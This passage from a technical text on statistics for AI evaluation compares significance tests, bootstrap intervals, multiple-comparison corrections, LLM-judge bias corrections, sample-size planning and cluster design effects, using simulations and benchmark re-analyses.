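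However, it also recommends correcting whenever researchers test several hypotheses related to one theory, because they have several chances to reach a conclusion. This criterion is more useful than counting the tests in a report. If a clinic already uses A and is considering only B, only the test between A and B can lead it to switch, so the results for C and D are irrelevant. If researchers will announce any difference they find among the four systems, any of the six pairwise tests could lead to an announcement, so all six belong in the family.

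A conclusion that requires every one of several tests to be significant needs no correction. Suppose the evaluator had planned to claim that D is cheaper than all the others only if all three of its comparisons were significant. If the claim is false, at least one of the three null hypotheses is true, and the chance of rejecting that one is at most 5%. The three p-values are 0.004, 0.009 and 0.045, so the claim would stand. Lamberti has a similar rule for correctness, requiring an effect under both of two scoring methods.

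The usual reply to both objections is to declare the primary comparisons in advance. The family then no longer depends on how someone divides up the results, and correcting for a short list loses little power. Lamberti did this for follow-up experiments on the format of code-review comments, treating five locally run models as confirmatory and applying Holm's correction across them for each experiment and outcome. The two Claude models were exploratory because their reference runs were three months older. An evaluator who had named A–B as the only primary comparison could report its p-value of 0.025 without correction and present the other five comparisons as exploratory.

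An evaluator with several primary comparisons can also fix their order and test each at the full 5% level, stopping at the first nonsignificant result. The procedure can make a false rejection only if it rejects the first true null in the list, which happens with probability at most 5%. With the order A–B, B–D, A–D, all three comparisons are significant, one more than under Holm's method. But the order has to come from prior knowledge, not the results, and a poor order can stop the testing too early. If the evaluator had put A–C first, its p-value of 0.60 would have ended the sequence before any other comparison was tested.

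## Simulations in which the true difference is known

The sign-flip test's exact guarantee requires symmetry, and the guarantees for the bootstrap and some corrections require large samples. A simulation can show how well these methods perform when those conditions fail. The researcher draws hundreds or thousands of artificial studies from a population with a known true difference, applies the same method to each, and counts the rejections and the intervals that contain the true difference. The share of rejections estimates the Type I error rate if the true difference is zero, and power otherwise.

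In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used simulations rather than real outputs because any two real systems probably differ at least slightly. They generated differences that are symmetric around zero, which satisfies the assumptions of both tests they compared, a paired permutation test and a paired Z-test. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how the tests behave when the mean difference is zero and the distribution is asymmetric.

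The measured error rates are also noisy. With 300 artificial studies, the measured rate for a test whose true error rate is exactly 5% has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Among several hundred scenarios, the highest measured rate would often be about 9% by chance.

### Bootstrap intervals with 15 to 100 items

Arawjo used simulations, mostly with 15 to 100 items, to choose the default methods in *evalstats*. The simulations cover binary (pass or fail) scores, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. The binary pass rates run from 2% to 98%, and the other scores include skewed, two-peaked and zero-heavy distributions. The true differences are 0, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations, and the two systems' scores range from almost unrelated to almost identical. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark as the population.

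The percentile bootstrap should cover the true paired difference 95% of the time. Its actual coverage was as follows:

| Items | Binary, synthetic | Binary, real | Continuous, synthetic | Continuous, real | Ratings 1–5, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 63% | 83% | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| 30 | 76% | 91% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| 50 | 83% | 94% | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| 80 | 87% | 95% | 94% | 96% | 94% |
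| 100 | 89% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 95% |

Over all sample sizes, the synthetic averages are 78% for binary scores and 93% for the other two types.

The shortfall for continuous scores is about what theory predicts. With 15 normally distributed differences, the percentile interval extends about 1.96 × √(14/15) = 1.89 standard errors from the mean, but 95% coverage requires 2.14, from the t-distribution. The narrower width alone would reduce coverage to 92%. The ordinary t interval, which uses 2.14, averaged 94.9% coverage.

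The bootstrap has a more serious problem with binary scores. In one of Arawjo's scenarios, both systems pass 90% of items, B alone passes another 8%, and A never passes alone, so B is better by 8 points. A sample of 15 items has a 0.92¹⁵ = 29% chance of containing no item on which the systems differ, and the bootstrap interval is then the single point zero. An exact calculation for this scenario gives 71% coverage.

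### Poor coverage with few false rejections

On the synthetic binary data, the percentile bootstrap had a Type I error rate of only 2.3%, although its intervals missed the true difference 22% of the time. The two figures come from different scenarios, since Type I errors can happen only when the true difference is zero. An interval that has collapsed to zero is correct in that case. If the true difference is 8 points, the interval misses it, but this does not count as a false rejection.

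An evaluator who only checks whether the interval excludes zero is therefore fairly safe from false claims of a difference. But in at least 29% of studies with 15 items, the collapsed interval would appear to prove that the two systems in this scenario are equivalent within a margin of 5 points.

Scenarios in which nearly all disagreements favour one system are probably not the main cause of the low binary average. Arawjo included a set of these scenarios and did not report an average without them. In two of the most extreme cases, B alone passes 38% or 52% of items and A almost never passes alone. By exact calculation, the percentile interval covers the true difference about 94% and 96% of the time with 15 items, far above the 63% average.

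Coverage suffers much more when the systems rarely disagree. Suppose A passes 2% of items and B passes those plus another 2.8%, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. About 65% of 15-item samples would then contain no discordant item, so coverage could not exceed 35%. Coverage was better on the real benchmarks than on the synthetic data at every sample size, perhaps because the benchmarks' pass rates were less extreme, but their 83% coverage at 15 items is still poor.

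On synthetic binary scores, the more refined bootstrap intervals had worse coverage than the percentile interval, averaging 73% for BCa and 76% for the studentised interval. Their Type I error rates were also higher, at 7.2% and 8.6%. For continuous scores, the studentised interval improved coverage to 94.6%, but this was no better than the t interval's.

For binary scores, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, whose coverage averaged 97.9% and was at least 91.7% in every synthetic scenario. The method adds one imaginary item to each of the two kinds of discordant result, then applies a normal-approximation formula. With no discordant items among 15, the interval is plus or minus 16 percentage points. Adding imaginary items resembles the Laplace correction that Margineantu and Dietterich added to their bootstrap.

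Bonett–Price intervals are safer than percentile intervals, but they make it harder to find real differences in small samples. Arawjo wrote eight prompts for sorting support tickets and ran each on 120 tickets, which served as the population. The 28 pairwise comparisons used samples of 20 tickets and Šidák's correction, which is nearly the same as Bonferroni's. At least one of the 28 percentile intervals missed its true difference in about 90% of samples. Correction can't widen an interval of zero width, because all of its percentiles are equal. At least one Bonett–Price interval missed its true difference in 0.6% of samples, but the intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3%. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97% of samples.

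### The sign-flip test and its competitors

Arawjo also compared tests on samples of 20 to 100 items. Each cell below gives the Type I error rate and then the power, averaged over the synthetic scenarios.

| Test | Binary | Continuous | Ratings 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip (permutation) | 1.0%, 28% | 4.8%, 54% | 2.7%, 43% |
| McNemar, mid-p version | 1.9%, 33% | – | – |
| Paired t-test | 2.8%, 37% | 4.9%, 54% | 4.7%, 49% |
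| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 2.7%, 35% | 4.8%, 54% | 4.1%, 47% |
| Bootstrap | 2.9%, 37% | 6.6%, 58% | 5.7%, 52% |

For continuous scores, the sign-flip test and the t-test are practically interchangeable. The bootstrap has more power, but at least part of the extra power comes from rejecting too often when there is no difference.

The sign-flip test is conservative with binary scores because it needs at least six discordant items to reach significance, and many small samples have fewer. Its false-positive rate was 0.3% with 20 items and 1.8% with 100. The test is also conservative with ratings, though less so. Rating differences are whole numbers, so many sign patterns tie with the observed total, and the test counts every tie as extreme.

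The *mid-p* version of McNemar's test counts only half the probability of the observed split. Five discordant items in one direction then give p = 0.031 instead of 0.0625, which is significant at the 5% level. However, the mid-p version loses the exact test's guarantee that the false positive rate is at most 5%. When exactly five items are discordant and the null is true, all five point the same way 6.25% of the time, and the test wrongly rejects. In Arawjo's simulations, samples with too few discordant items to reject at all more than offset this excess.

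The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Arawjo recommends for numeric scores, is a poor choice for mean costs because it replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks. In the triage data, the 45 differences of size 1 share an average rank of 23, and the 14 of size 10 share an average rank of 52.5. The test therefore counts a miss as about 2.3 false alarms instead of 10, and its p-value is about 0.47 rather than 0.025. Doubling the cost of a miss would not change that p-value.

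These results also provide little evidence about the gap between the symmetry null and the mean null. Arawjo created a true null from real benchmark results by randomly swapping the two systems' scores on each item, which makes the differences exactly symmetric. The sign-flip test is guaranteed to control its error rate on such data. In the synthetic null scenarios, both systems' scores come from the same distribution, so the differences should be symmetric too.

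### Corrections compared

For multiple comparisons, Arawjo simulated 3, 5, 10 and 20 systems with 15 to 1,000 items. He measured the family-wise error rate (FWER) and *best-system power*, the share of studies in which the truly best system differs significantly from every other. Each cell gives the FWER, then the power.

| Correction | Binary | Continuous | Ratings 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3%, 21.0% | 3.1%, 39.3% | 2.9%, 38.2% |
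| Holm | 2.3%, 21.9% | 3.1%, 40.5% | 2.9%, 39.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3%, 22.8% | 3.1%, 41.6% | 2.9%, 40.5% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5%, 22.8% | 4.0%, 41.5% | 4.3%, 40.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6%, 22.9% | 4.9%, 41.6% | 4.8%, 40.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5%, 26.0% | 3.5%, 45.5% | 3.2%, 44.4% |

The choice among the methods that control the FWER makes little difference to power. The most powerful of them gains about two points over Bonferroni. The resampling methods come closer to the permitted 5% error rate, but they have almost no advantage over Shaffer's method, which only changes Holm's divisors. On real binary benchmarks with three or five systems, Shaffer's method had slightly more power (15.1%) than Romano–Wolf (14.3%) or Westfall–Young (14.4%).

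Romano–Wolf was also unreliable in very small samples. On the real benchmarks, its FWER was 7.8% with 10 items and 3.1% with 20. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's method for fewer items or whenever any system has fewer than five results with its rarer outcome. Westfall–Young's FWER was closest to 5% on average but reached 6.9% on binary scores with 50 items, and the method took about 40 times as long to run as Romano–Wolf.

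In Arawjo's simulations, Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer have identical error rates at every sample size and number of systems. This strongly suggests that Arawjo measured the FWER only when no systems differed. In that case, every rejection is false, and all three methods reject at least one hypothesis exactly when the smallest p-value is at most α/m.

It would also explain why Benjamini–Hochberg appears to control the FWER, which equals the false discovery rate when every null is true. The procedure loses this control once some systems differ. If four systems are equally good and a fifth is so poor that all four comparisons with it are always significant, a false rejection occurs whenever the smallest of the other six p-values is at most 5 × 0.05/10 = 0.025. In large samples with equal variances and correlations, this happens about 11% of the time, so the FWER is at least 11%. Benjamini–Hochberg's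 higher power in the table comes with this weaker guarantee.

Simultaneous bootstrap intervals, like single ones, missed true differences too often when studies had few items. On synthetic binary scores, maxT intervals contained all the true differences in only 78% of studies with 15 items, compared with 95% of studies with 100. Across all sample sizes, they contained all the true differences in 95% of studies when the systems were equally good and 86% when they differed.

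### Larger samples and other score types

Kotawala's calibration study gave much more favourable results for the paired bootstrap. It simulated pairs of binary scores with 500 items, pass rates of 50%, 70% or 90%, and various correlations. Across five combinations of these settings, with 1,500 simulated studies each, the bootstrap's Type I error rate stayed within 0.9 percentage points of 5%. A test with a true error rate of exactly 5% would show a deviation of about that size by chance.

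Kotawala also chose true differences that should give 80% power. The median power was 79% for the bootstrap, the mid-p test and the large-sample version of McNemar's test, and 76% for the exact version, which is the same as the sign-flip test for binary scores. The exact test's disadvantage of about three points is smaller than the nine-point gap between it and the t-test in Arawjo's smaller samples. In a further check on mildly skewed graded scores, the number of items the bootstrap needed for 80% power was within 6% of the t-test formula's prediction.

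The two sets of results are compatible because the number of discordant items matters more than the total number of items. Even with a 90% pass rate and highly correlated systems, a sample of 500 would contain about 40 discordant items. In the 8-point scenario above, a sample of 15 contains an average of 1.2. Kotawala also measured false rejections and power, not coverage, so the study would not have revealed intervals that collapse to zero.

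Normal approximations fail in small samples for much the same reason. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for a single model's accuracy, based on the normal approximation, contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both did well.

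Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures when comparing two models and when questions came in groups, such as several questions about one passage. For grouped questions, neither the ordinary standard error nor the cluster-adjusted one gave correct coverage in small samples. They recommend Bayesian methods for these more complicated cases. For paired binary scores, however, Arawjo reports that their Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, and that Bonett–Price has better worst-case coverage and runs much faster.

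*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) reports that, on simulated search-engine scores, the t-test and the permutation test kept their Type I error rates at the chosen level and behaved almost identically. The null-shifted bootstrap tended to produce p-values that were too small.

The evidence is therefore against using ordinary bootstrap intervals for binary scores with fewer than about 100 items. They work well with several hundred items and a few dozen disagreements. For continuous or rating scores, their errors are modest even at 30 items, and the t interval is at least as good.

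### Rare, expensive errors

None of these simulated scores resembles the triage costs. A score between 0 and 1, or from 1 to 5, can be skewed, but no single item can outweigh all the others in a sample of 100. With costs of 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 1 and 20, a few items can dominate even a large sample.

An exact calculation can fill part of this gap. In the earlier threshold example, where a rare +20 balances many differences of −1, the false rejection rates for a nominal 5% test are:

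| Items | Sign-flip test | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 39% |
| 100 | 14% | 7% |
| 400 | 6.5% | 7% |

With 20 items, the sign-flip test and the bootstrap both fail because the sample often contains no item with a difference of +20. With 100 items, the expected number of such items is 4.8. The sign-flip test rejects when there are two or fewer, which happens 14% of the time. The bootstrap rejects when there is at most one (5%) or at least ten (2%).

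The bootstrap did better at 100 items, but the sign-flip test had the lower error rate in Arawjo's continuous data, so neither ranking holds in general. An evaluator with unequal costs would do better to run a simulation with the actual cost table, the planned number of items, and plausible error rates that make the two systems' mean costs equal.

### When the scores are biased

Every method so far treats the recorded scores as correct. If the scoring favours one system, the average difference is biased, and a larger sample makes a false rejection more likely. Suppose that the true difference is zero but the scorer adds a tenth of a standard deviation to every difference. A 5% test will then reject 17% of the time with 100 items and 89% of the time with 1,000.

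In the triage example, bias could enter through the reference answers. If a language model decides which cases were truly urgent, it might wrongly label 6 of the 12 emergencies that only A missed as not urgent. A would then appear correct on those 6 cases and B would appear to have raised false alarms, so the difference on each would change from +10 to −1. The total would fall from 85 to 19, and the evidence for B would disappear.

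Arawjo measured false positives from language model judges on real data that also had human scores. Uncorrected paired t-tests rejected true null hypotheses 79% of the time, and a correction based on human labels for some of the items reduced this to 5%. The 79% comes from a deliberately harsh setup in which a different judge scored each of the two groups, so differences between the judges looked like differences between the systems. On synthetic data with a range of judge biases, the uncorrected rate averaged 15%.

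Using the same judge for both systems removes any bias that adds the same amount to every score, but not a preference for something that one system does more often. In another of Arawjo's examples, built from synthetic data, a writing style improved feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge favored longer feedback. The judge's scores put the improved version 0.08 points behind, even though their agreement with the human scores was high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With human labels for 15 items per version, the estimate changed to 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

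The correction, called *prediction-powered inference*, combines a small set of human labels with a large set of judge scores:

$$\hat d=\bar h_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\left(\bar j_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar j_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Here h̄ is the mean difference according to the human labels, and the two j̄ terms are the mean differences according to the judge on the unlabelled and labelled items. If the evaluator chose the labelled items at random, the judge's bias is the same on average in both terms, so it cancels. The weight λ is near 1 for an accurate judge and near 0 for a useless one.

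The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's differences and the human ones. With n labelled items out of N, the effective number of human labels is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

If clinicians labelled 100 of the 400 triage cases and ρ² were 0.4, the result would be about as precise as one from 143 human labels. Arawjo suggests a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human labels. But a random 30 of the 400 cases would contain one of the 14 decisive misses on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. Advice based on bounded scores may therefore be too optimistic for costs like these.

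With a fixed cost table, a simpler remedy is for the clinicians to check only the 59 cases on which A and B decided differently. When both systems make the same decision on a case, their costs are equal whatever the correct answer is, so the judge's errors on the other 341 cases cannot affect the cost difference.

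## Re-analyses of recorded outputs: detectable differences and related items

Recorded outputs come from real systems on real test items, so they keep the dependence between similar items, the skew and the ties that occur in practice. Because the true difference is unknown, an analyst can't count false rejections as in a simulation. The analyst can still check whether different tests agree, how small a difference a test set can detect, and whether a result depends on a few related items.

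### Five tests on 18,820 pairs of search systems

In 2007, Smucker and colleagues compared five significance tests on search systems from TREC, a series of evaluations in which research groups run their systems on the same queries. Each system had a score between 0 and 1 on each of 50 queries, and the researchers tested every pair of systems within each of five evaluations.

The first column of numbers below gives the p-values for one pair, with mean scores of 0.258 and 0.206. The second shows how far each test's p-value typically was (root mean square) from the sign-flip test's over 11,986 pairs, excluding those where every test gave p < 0.0001. The last column gives the results of the same tests on the triage data.

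| Test | p for one pair of search systems | Typical distance from the sign-flip p | p for the triage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip | 0.014 | – | 0.025 |
| Paired t-test | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| Null-shifted bootstrap | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 0.056 | 0.153 | 0.47 |
| Sign test | 0.32 | 0.256 | 0.60 |

The first three tests would usually lead a researcher to the same conclusion. The bootstrap's p-values tended to be slightly smaller than those of the other two, and adding 0.005 to each improved the agreement. The last two tests differ because they don't test the mean. The sign test only counts how many queries each system is ahead on, and the better system in the example was ahead on just 29 of the 50.

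Smucker and colleagues treated the sign-flip p-value as correct and counted the other tests' disagreements with it as misses and false alarms. That makes sense for a researcher who reports a difference in means, but two tests can agree and both be wrong, as the sign-flip test and the percentile bootstrap often are in the earlier threshold example with 20 items. Search scores are less prone to this problem because they range from 0 to 1, which limits how large a rare difference can be.

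The number of pairs also overstates the evidence. All 18,820 come from 407 sets of search results and five sets of queries, so each set of results appears in 39 to 128 pairs.

### How many items a difference needs

*N\** is the number of items at which a test has a chosen power to detect a true mean difference δ:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here σ_D is the standard deviation of the cost differences. For a two-sided test at 5% with 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. The test rejects when the observed mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of studies, the observed mean is no more than 0.84 standard errors below δ. So δ must be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero, and setting σ_D/√N equal to δ/2.80 gives the formula.

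In the triage data, σ_D is 1.89 and the observed difference is 0.2125, so N\* is about 620 cases. The study had 400. If the true difference were exactly 0.2125, a new study of 400 cases would detect it about 61% of the time. With 400 cases, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 0.265 per case. For the accuracy gap of 1.25 points, N\* is about 7,400.

The observed difference is a poor basis for planning, though. The percentile interval for the triage difference runs from 0.035 to 0.405, and the formula gives 23,000 cases for the lower value and 170 for the upper. An evaluator should choose δ from the consequences of the decision and use past data only to estimate σ_D. A clinic that would switch systems for a saving of 0.1 per case needs about 2,800 cases. Even σ_D is uncertain here, because it depends mainly on the 14 emergencies that only one system missed.

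Planners who adapt an unpaired sample-size formula to a paired study can underestimate the required number of items by about half if the formula includes the variance of only one system. In an example from Kotawala, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, and a paired study needs 1,028 items. The usual unpaired formula gives 1,471 items per system, and multiplying by 1 − 0.3 gives 1,030. A formula with only one system's variance gives 736, which the same multiplication reduces to 515.

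Kotawala also checked N\* on recorded answers by treating a full benchmark as the population. For three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, he drew N\* questions at random 1,000 times and applied McNemar's test to each draw. The test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the draws. With 20% fewer questions, it did so in 69% to 72%.

### Forty gaps on a leaderboard

The same paper, from May 2026, applies the formula to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired public ranking. Kotawala compared every pair of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, 40 comparisons in all. In 11 of them, the benchmark had fewer questions than N\* for the observed gap. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests, this was true of 14.

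| Observed gap, in percentage points | Comparisons | Short of N\* | Short of N\* after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| More than 5 | 23 | 0 | 1 |

When δ is the observed gap, reaching N\* means the gap is at least 2.80 standard errors from zero, or equivalently p ≤ 0.005. Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the comparison with N\* adds no information to the p-value. The 11 comparisons counted are therefore those with p > 0.005, and some of them are significant at the usual 5% level.

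One comparison falls almost exactly on the 5% threshold. On HellaSwag, a set of 10,042 questions about everyday situations, Gemma-7B alone answers 295 correctly and Llama-3-8B alone answers 249, a gap of 0.46 percentage points. The large-sample version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049, and the exact version, which is the sign-flip test, gives p = 0.054. They differ only because the large-sample version replaces a count of whole questions with a smooth curve, so an evaluator who declares a winner under one and a tie under the other is reading too much into the threshold. N\* for this gap is 20,255, about twice the size of the benchmark. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a repeat of the study would reach significance only about half the time.

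Having fewer than N\* items doesn't show that two systems are equal. On Winogrande, a set of 1,267 questions about pronouns, Mistral-7B-Instruct alone is right on 121 and Llama-3-8B alone is right on 120. N\* is 2.4 million, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.3 to 2.5 points, so either model could be two points better.

Another pair, from the harder MMLU-Pro set, also has fewer questions than its N\*, with 12,032 against 34,092. These two closely related models differ on only 52 questions, split 32 to 20, and the interval for their gap runs from −0.02 to 0.22 points. With a margin of half a point, an evaluator could declare this second pair equivalent, while the first remains undecided. An evaluator can tell the two situations apart from the intervals, but not from N\* alone.

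These figures also assume a fixed number of items. An evaluator who keeps adding items and stops as soon as the difference is significant has many chances to reject falsely. Tests that stay valid at any stopping point need stronger evidence, and Kotawala estimates that they roughly double N\*. By that standard, too, 14 of the 40 comparisons fall short.

### The design effect

All of these calculations treat the items as independent. Test sets often contain *clusters* of related items, such as cases written from one template or questions about one passage. If the cost differences within a cluster tend to be similar, a second item from the same cluster adds less information than an item from a new one.

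Suppose every cluster has m items, and let the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) be the correlation between the cost differences on two items from the same cluster. The total difference in a cluster then has variance

$$m\,\sigma_D^2+m(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}\,\sigma_D^2$$

The first term comes from the m individual variances and the second from the m(m − 1) covariances. Independent items would leave only the first term, so clustering multiplies the variance of the mean by

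$$\mathrm{DE}=1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}$$

This factor is the *design effect*. It multiplies N\* as well, while the standard error grows by its square root.

If the 400 triage cases came from 40 templates with 10 cases each, an ICC of 0.1 would give a design effect of 1.9. The 400 cases would be equivalent to about 210 independent ones, and N\* would rise from 620 to about 1,180. The standard error would rise from 0.094 to 0.130. The observed difference would then be 1.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2.25, and would no longer be significant.

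The ICC in this formula is for the cost differences, not the costs themselves. A template that is equally hard for both systems does not raise it, because pairing removes the shared difficulty. The differences are correlated within templates when A does better on one template and B does better on another.

### Repeated runs are not new items

Repeated runs of the same systems on one item also form a cluster. If both systems are deterministic, every run gives the same difference, so the ICC is 1 and the design effect equals the number of runs. An evaluator who ran the triage software three times and analysed the 1,200 rows as if they were independent would get a difference 3.9 standard errors from zero instead of 2.25, and a p-value of about 0.0001 instead of 0.025, although the extra runs contain no new information.

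Averaging several runs of a language model reduces the noise, but the number of independent units is still the number of items. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, studied whether irrelevant text changes a model's choices on 24 tasks. They presented each task in six formats and two answer orders and drew 10 answers for each combination, giving 2,880 answers per model in each condition. They averaged the results within each task and weighted the tasks equally. For Claude Opus 4.7, reading about other people's bad experiences lowered the share of less cautious choices by 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 23 to 57. Treating the 2,880 answers per condition as independent would have given an interval of about 2 points either side.

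Accounting for clusters doesn't always change the conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge 1,200 pairs of research proposals, each in both presentation orders. They combined the two verdicts on each pair, since counting them separately would double the apparent sample. The pairs were also related, because each of 200 groups of papers supplied six. Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

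### Flipping and resampling whole clusters

The sign-flip test can allow for clusters if the analyst draws one random sign per cluster and applies it to every difference in that cluster. This is the same as adding up the differences within each cluster and applying the ordinary test to the totals. Items within a cluster can depend on one another in any way, but the clusters must be independent, and under the null hypothesis each cluster's list of differences must be as likely as the same list with every sign reversed.

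The *cluster bootstrap* draws whole clusters with replacement and keeps every item in each one. The analyst divides the total difference in each resample by the number of items in it, which varies between resamples if the clusters have different sizes.

Suppose that, in the triage data, 6 of the 12 emergencies that only A missed came from one template and all the other cases were unrelated. The 6 cases now share a sign, so a single coin toss adds or subtracts 60. If their sign is negative, the total can't reach the observed 85, whatever the other signs are. If it is positive, the total reaches 85 about 20% of the time. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.20 instead of 0.025, even though every decision and cost is the same.

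### Fourteen subjects in MMLU-Pro

Kotawala applied the design effect to the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro in the second version of the leaderboard. Of the 9 adjacent pairs, 4 fell short of N\* assuming independent questions, and 6 fell short when the benchmark's 14 subjects were treated as clusters.

The median within-subject correlation (ICC) was only 0.001, but subjects average 859 questions, so even that gives a design effect of nearly 2. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the ICC was 0.036 and the design effect 31.5. N\* for their 6.6-point gap rose from 433 questions to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. That gap is still significant at 5%, since it is 2.6 cluster-adjusted standard errors from zero. The 1.9-point gap between the fifth and sixth models is no longer significant, because the same adjustment raises its p-value from 0.00006 to about 0.12.

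The count also depends on how the analyst groups the questions:

| Grouping | Number of groups | Pairs short of N\*, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 14 | 4 |
| Each subject split in half | 28 | 5 |
| Subjects | 14 | 6 |
| Quarters by difficulty | 4 | 9 |

The random groups are a check, and as expected, they give the same count as independent questions. Splitting each subject in half lowers the design effect because the groups are smaller, but the two halves are still related, so this grouping understates the uncertainty. The quarters by difficulty probably overstate it, because Kotawala formed them from the ten models' own accuracy and they cover the whole range of difficulty. A new test set therefore wouldn't contain a difficulty group outside these four.

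Even the subjects count as clusters only for some claims. An evaluator who wants to know which model is better on new questions from the same 14 subjects, in the same proportions, can treat the subjects as fixed and use the question-level analysis. For a claim about academic questions in general, the sample is 14 subjects rather than 12,032 questions, because other subjects could favour the other model. In triage, medical conditions may be like the fixed subjects, because the same conditions will keep appearing. Hospitals count as clusters if the software will be used in hospitals that the test set doesn't include.

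### A phishing result that came from one template

In the October 2026 benchmark that scored phishing decisions with a cost table, Sharma and colleagues compared two ways of using the same model, Jev. One takes the model's most probable answer, and the other applies Elkan's lowest-expected-cost rule to its probabilities, counting a missed attack as equal to 20 false alarms.

On 500 emails, using the probabilities cost 1,620 more per 10,000 decisions, with a 95% interval from 820 less to 3,740 more. On 3,000 fresh emails, the extra cost was 1,540, and resampling individual emails gave an interval of 540 to 2,487, which excludes zero. Resampling whole email templates instead gave no significant difference, because the extra cost came from a single template.

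The program that writes the emails can produce only about 590 distinct texts, apart from differences in digits, so many of the 3,000 emails were near-copies of one another. Enlarging the sample therefore narrowed the email-level interval without testing the model on new kinds of email.

The same check changed two of six results on assigning priorities to support tickets. The penalty is 2 for each level a priority is set too low and 1 for each level too high. The table shows how much the total penalty per 10,000 tickets falls when the software uses each model's probabilities, with 95% intervals from resampling the 500 tickets and from resampling their 15 templates. Laya and Kev are open-weight models.

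| Model | Saving | Resampling tickets | Resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −1,220 | −1,500 to −940 | −2,040 to −600 |
| Laya, English | 900 | 280 to 1,540 | −380 to 2,580 |
| Laya, typed decisions | 1,122 | 441 to 1,824 | −410 to 2,510 |
| Kev-0.8B | 3,720 | 2,180 to 5,240 | 1,120 to 6,300 |
| Kev-4B | 3,980 | 3,000 to 4,960 | 2,140 to 5,780 |
| Kev-9B | −3,180 | −3,660 to −2,720 | −3,800 to −2,530 |

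The template intervals are 1.35 to 2.6 times as wide, which corresponds to design effects of roughly 2 to 7. Neither Laya result remains significant, but the larger savings and losses are still clear.

### Random signs for whole classes

Re-analysis usually can't measure error rates, but Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, created a null hypothesis from real data. The November 2026 study compares ways of wording requests to models that choose from a list of options. Each item's correct answer determines its class. For each class, Bodner drew a random sign and applied it to all the real paired differences in that class. Over many draws the average effect is zero, but the classes still differ from one another as much as they did in the original data.

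At a nominal level of 5%, the three methods rejected this null as follows:

| Method | Rejections |
|---|---|
| Resampling items | 38–46% |
| Resampling classes, 8 to 25 classes | 8.5–8.8% |
| Resampling classes, 49 or more classes | 5.85% |
| Wild-cluster bootstrap | about 5% |

Under a normal approximation, error rates of 38% to 46% correspond to design effects of about 5 to 7, similar to the largest design effects in the ticket data. After these results, Bodner no longer counted a finding as confirmed if it held only when items were resampled, except in a data set with just two classes.

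In the stress test, the random signs average to zero over many draws, but in any one draw the classes with positive signs can outweigh the others. An item-level test that rejects may then be right about those particular classes. The 38% to 46% is the error rate only for a claim about classes in general, which raises the same question as the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

The test also favours methods that give whole classes random signs. Its null hypothesis is symmetric by construction, so flipping the signs of whole classes is exact, and the wild-cluster bootstrap works in much the same way. The bootstrap's good result is therefore little evidence of how it performs when class effects are skewed, such as when a few classes have large gains and many have small losses.

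An evaluator can run the same check on a new comparison in a few minutes by repeatedly and randomly flipping the signs of all the differences in a template together. If the item-level test rejects far more than 5% of the time under these flips, its p-value is unreliable for claims about new templates.

### When there are few clusters

The cluster bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters, just as the ordinary bootstrap does when there are few items. If the cluster totals are normally distributed and the clusters are equal in size, the percentile interval misses the true value about 11% of the time with 8 clusters and 7% with 25. Bodner's measured rates are close to these. The template intervals for the support tickets are based on 15 templates, so they are probably a little too narrow.

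One remedy is to calculate the mean difference in each cluster and apply a t-test to those means, using the number of clusters as the sample size. The significance threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.16 with 14 clusters and to 2.78 with 5. This test gives each cluster equal weight, so if the clusters differ in size, the result may not be the average the evaluator wants.

Flipping the signs of whole clusters keeps the item weights and is exact under symmetry. But p < 0.05 now requires at least six clusters with non-zero totals, however many items they contain, instead of the earlier minimum of six discordant items.

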